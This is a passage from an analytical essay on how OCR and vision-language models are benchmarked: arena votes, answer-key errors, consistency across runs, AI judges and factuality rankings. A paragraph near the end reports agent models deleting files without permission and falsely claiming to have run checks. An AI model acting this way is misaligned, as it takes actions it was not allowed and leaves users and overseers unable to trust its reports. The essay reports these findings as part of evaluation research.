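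At low reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 96.6% on transcriptions and GPT-6.1 Terra scores 96.7%. On single values, Carbon gets 80.4% right and Terra 70.9%, so Terra makes about 50% more errors. The two categories use different images, so the scoring rules don't explain the whole contrast. But a buyer who saw only the transcription scores would think the models were equally good at reading numbers.

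Roboflow also lists speed and cost separately, which isn't possible with a single arena score. More reasoning raises Carbon's overall score from 87.2% to 89.7%, but takes 91 seconds per image instead of 7.5 and costs about 19 times as much.

### What goes wrong with answer keys

The answer key can be wrong. If 2% of its labels are mistaken, a model that reads every page perfectly scores about 98%, and another model can beat it only by making the same mistakes as the key. Doulcet and colleagues reused 2,024 pages from their earlier test, but extended and corrected the labels. They also reviewed each program's lowest-scoring pages at least three times to look for faults in the key or the scoring. This finds labels that cause right answers to be marked wrong. It is less likely to find a label that contains the same mistake as the models, because that mistake doesn't lower their scores.

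A harmless difference in format can also lower a score more than a real error does. If a model marks the three cells in the top row of the small table as headings and the key doesn't, TEDS falls to 1 − 3/13, or 77%, although every value is right, whereas the table with the wrong total scored 98%. *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026) describes a similar fault in version 1.5 of OmniDocBench, where a correct multi-line formula could drop from full marks to almost zero if the model divided it into different blocks from those in the key.

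*RankShift* measured how much such choices affect a ranking by scoring the same outputs from 16 models against two formats of OmniDocBench's answer key. Changing the format reversed the order of nearly a third of all pairs of models when the scoring program matched the text piece by piece, but only about one pair in nine when it compared each page as one long string.

Published tests can also leak into training data, and a high score then partly measures memorization. Horn and Keuper built their test pages from tables in scientific papers posted in December 2025, after all 21 programs they tested had been released. They can generate new pages the same way when these leak into training data.

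Developers can train a model for a benchmark without seeing the benchmark's pages. Poznanski and colleagues trained olmOCR 2 on 30,381 automatically generated tests of the same kinds as those in olmOCR-Bench. Together with a few other changes, this raised its table score from 72.9% to 84.9%. The model probably did get better at reading tables, but unlike most of its competitors, it was also trained on what this benchmark rewards.

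Benchmarks can also be too easy or too narrow. According to *MinerU2.5-Pro*, OmniDocBench 1.5 had virtually no hard pages, so it could hardly separate the leading models. Version 1.6 adds a set of hard pages. *FinixDoc* (2026) describes the older pages as relatively clean and digitally native, meaning they were created as computer files rather than on paper. olmOCR-Bench covers only English. A firm that receives its invoices as phone photographs in four languages learns little from either test. *RankShift* found that about a quarter of model pairs changed order between rankings based on different kinds of page, such as newspapers and textbooks.

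Arenas avoid much of this because visitors keep uploading new documents of the kinds they want to read. *RankShift* also points out that a pass/fail test finds only the kinds of failure its makers thought of. Arena visitors can vote against an answer for any failure they notice, such as a missing signature, even if nobody has written a test for it.

An arena could combine the two methods. Each month it could take a random sample of recent uploads, with their owners' permission, and pay people to type out the text twice. It could then score every model on those pages and replace the pages the next month.

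### Why one run is not enough

A model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, as Gemini 3 did with a question about the viscosity of argon. Roboflow's *Vision Evals* (2026) therefore averages three runs for most of its tasks, though not yet for OCR, and shows how much the runs differed.

*Humanity's First Exam*, a paper by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), tested 18 models for consistency on questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 prompts in groups of four close variants. The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 86%.

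Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. The test probably exaggerates how often models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries.

The drop from about 97% to 86% suggests that many of a model's errors fall on different questions from run to run. A model that misreads 3% of invoices would get about 1,500 of a firm's 50,000 wrong, and a second run might get a partly different 1,500 wrong. The firm could run every invoice twice and have a person check those where the two readings disagree, which would miss only the errors that occur both times.

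Whether a model answers correctly can also depend on how the question is worded. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) rephrased questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the median model, 64% of the questions it had originally got wrong were answered correctly under at least one other wording, and 18% of those it had got right were answered incorrectly under at least one. These are text problems, but a model may also read a page differently when asked to "transcribe this" than when asked to "extract the text".

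An arena averages out this kind of luck over thousands of battles. But each voter normally sees only one attempt from each model, so the votes don't show whether a model that read an invoice correctly could do so again.

### Repairs to arenas

Four premises link a higher rank to more correct answers. The first, that the rating summarises the votes faithfully, needs the least repair. One useful change would be to count a "both are bad" vote against both models, as NVIDIA's comparison tool does by lowering both ratings. If a group of models all misread invoices, their ratings would then fall below the starting value of 1500.

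The second premise is that voters favour the correct answer when they can identify it. An arena could help by asking separately which answer is more accurate and which is better presented. The bookkeeper could then reward the table's layout without endorsing its total. But factors other than accuracy can still affect the accuracy vote, as display speed did on Compar:IA when the text was the same.

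Another option is to make the answers look alike before anyone votes. *SciArena* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's arena for questions about scientific literature, converted all answers to plain text with the same citation style. This removes the advantage of bold text and headings, whereas style control has to estimate it after the vote. The method doesn't remove the advantage of length, and it wouldn't suit a test of page layout.

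The third premise, that voters can tell which answer is right, is the weakest. An arena could at least measure the problem by occasionally showing voters a page whose text it has already verified, with one correct transcription and one that contains a single wrong digit. About 400 votes on such pairs would show, to within 5 percentage points, how often voters choose the correct one. Most visitors vote too rarely for an arena to grade them individually, but it could publish an accuracy rate for all voters together and for each kind of error. No arena appears to have done so.

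The planted errors must resemble real ones, because voters can notice that an answer addresses the wrong question and still miss a factual error, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did. An arena with verified pages could also score the models on them directly, which for plain transcription would usually be a better use of the pages than asking people to vote.

Highlighting the differences between two answers could save voters a lot of work. If two answers transcribe the same table of 200 numbers, and each gets a different number wrong, the voter has two places to check instead of 400 numbers. The site could show the matching strip of the scan beside each difference. The highlighting would have to ignore harmless differences, such as 1250 for 1,250, or voters would soon stop looking at it.

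Horn and Keuper gave their raters a similar aid. Three people rated 518 extracted tables against the correct versions, on a screen that listed possible differences found by a language model. They largely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.89 between each person's ratings and the mean of the other two. The study had no comparison group without the list, so it doesn't show how much the list helped, and some of the agreement may come from all three relying on it.

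SciArena shows how expert voters can improve an arena. In its first four months, 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training, cast more than 13,000 votes. They agreed closely with each other (weighted kappa of 0.76) and even more closely with their own earlier verdicts (0.91). This consistency makes careless voting unlikely, although experts who agree can still be wrong.

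Ai2 retired the site in July 2026, after 1,693 users had cast 3,919 votes and left 985 comments explaining their choices. Citation quality came up in 23.4% of the comments, structure and readability in 13.2%, and factual accuracy in only 5.0%. The 5.0% figure understates the users' interest in accuracy, because the citation category includes whether the cited papers exist. But even people who look up scientific literature mentioned structure and readability more than twice as often as factual accuracy. The small number of votes also shows how hard it is to attract such people. Checking invoices takes more patience than expertise, so paying careful clerks to do it would probably work better than recruiting professors.

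The fourth premise, that nothing else differs between the two sides, is the easiest to satisfy. On Compar:IA, showing both answers at the same time and pace would have prevented the effect of the replayed answers.

Arenas should also give every entry a dated version name and keep its settings constant. Poznanski and colleagues raised the first olmOCR's benchmark score from 68.2 to 72.8 by changing how it sampled its output, without retraining the model. Correcting a mismatch in the order of text and image in the prompt added another three points. A buyer who runs the right version with the wrong settings could lose more accuracy than one who chooses the next model down.

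### Programs that vote

Arena added AutoEval to its leaderboards on 30 July 2026 to rank new models before enough people have voted on them. Arena trained a scoring program on millions of past votes to predict which answers people prefer. AutoEval has a new model answer real prompts from the site, then uses the scoring program to choose between those answers and other models' answers. The usual rating method then combines these automatic votes with human votes on the other models.

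Arena tested AutoEval on models released after April 2026, using a scoring program trained only on earlier votes. AutoEval's scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the later human scores. If two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval put them in the same order as the human scores more than 90% of the time. It works for image questions as well as text.

This is good evidence that AutoEval predicts votes, but not that it recognises correct answers. If most visitors would vote for the tidy table with the wrong total, a program that predicts their votes perfectly will pick that table too, and the human votes that arrive later will appear to confirm the choice.

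Training a model on such predictions can even lead people to accept more of its wrong answers, as Wen and colleagues found.

A VLM instructed to judge accuracy is a better candidate. *bpl-ocr-bench-results*, a small ranking by davanstrien, gives a VLM the original page and two transcriptions without the models' names, and the VLM chooses the more faithful one. The scores for four models range from 1452 to 1559, but even the first and last models' confidence intervals overlap because each model has fewer than 90 comparisons. The instructions help with the second premise because they concern accuracy rather than taste, but the VLM still has to find the errors.

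Doulcet and colleagues tried a similar method with Claude Haiku 5.5 as judge. It usually preferred a correct output to one with an error. When both outputs had errors, it chose the one with the more severe error in 29% of comparisons. It also often preferred one of two outputs that differed only in harmless formatting. The researchers used only one page and one judgement for each kind of comparison, and they took their instructions to the judge from Reducto, a competitor of LlamaIndex.

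In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had a model transcribe each of 748 tables eight times and an AI judge score every attempt without seeing the correct table. The judge gave equal scores to between 37.5% and 49.1% of the pairs of attempts that differed. None of the judges Kim tried was reliably better than random choice at picking the best attempt. Picking the best of one model's attempts is harder than comparing two different models, because the attempts are often nearly alike. Kim also used TEDS to decide which attempt was best, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be errors in TEDS.

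AI judges do much better when they have the correct answer. Horn and Keuper gave judges both the true table and the extracted one, and the judges' scores correlated at 0.93 with human ratings, compared with 0.68 for TEDS. Roboflow uses this approach for counting, identification and reasoning, with Gemini 3.5 Flash checking each answer against the ground truth. The judge then only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, without reading the image.

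To validate a VLM judge that works without an answer key, researchers could take pages whose text they have verified and pair each correct transcription with a copy containing one planted error, such as swapped digits, a missing line, an invented date or a shifted column. They should run the judge on each pair several times in each order. This would give a detection rate for each kind of error, which human votes can't provide. Pairs that differ only in format would show how often the judge reports an error where there is none.

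Some of the original pages should contain misspellings. Some of the VLMs that Lee and colleagues tested restored expected words, and a judge that does the same could prefer a transcription that silently corrects the misspellings to one that copies them. The judge should also come from a different company than the models it compares, because AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do, according to Arena (2026).

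### Arena's own checks on correctness

In July 2026, Arena added a factuality ranking to its Text and Search boards. A program extracts claims from the two answers in a battle, and search agents estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The answer with the higher average likelihood wins. In the combined ranking, these results count for 25% and human votes for 75%. Visitors have to turn the ranking on in the leaderboard's filters (Arena, *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, 2026).

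Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality, and described the two as "largely orthogonal". The correlation was weaker than the 0.71 that Jung and colleagues reported for mathematics. One reason may be that the factuality measure doesn't penalise a model for making no claims, so an evasive answer can do well on factuality and badly with voters. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as factuality received more weight. Voters generally preferred Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual.

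Arena has also begun to measure how models carry out tasks. In June 2026 it launched Agent Arena, which evaluates AI agents on visitors' real work. In October it published an Alignment Index based on 90,000 agent sessions with 27 models. Some models had deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they hadn't. A bookkeeper would find it hard to notice that a model had falsely claimed to check a total, because the answer would look the same if the model had checked it.

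The factuality ranking doesn't yet cover the Vision or Document boards. Its search agents look for evidence on the web, where they won't find the bookkeeper's invoice. For documents, they would have to check each claim against the uploaded file, which Arena already has.
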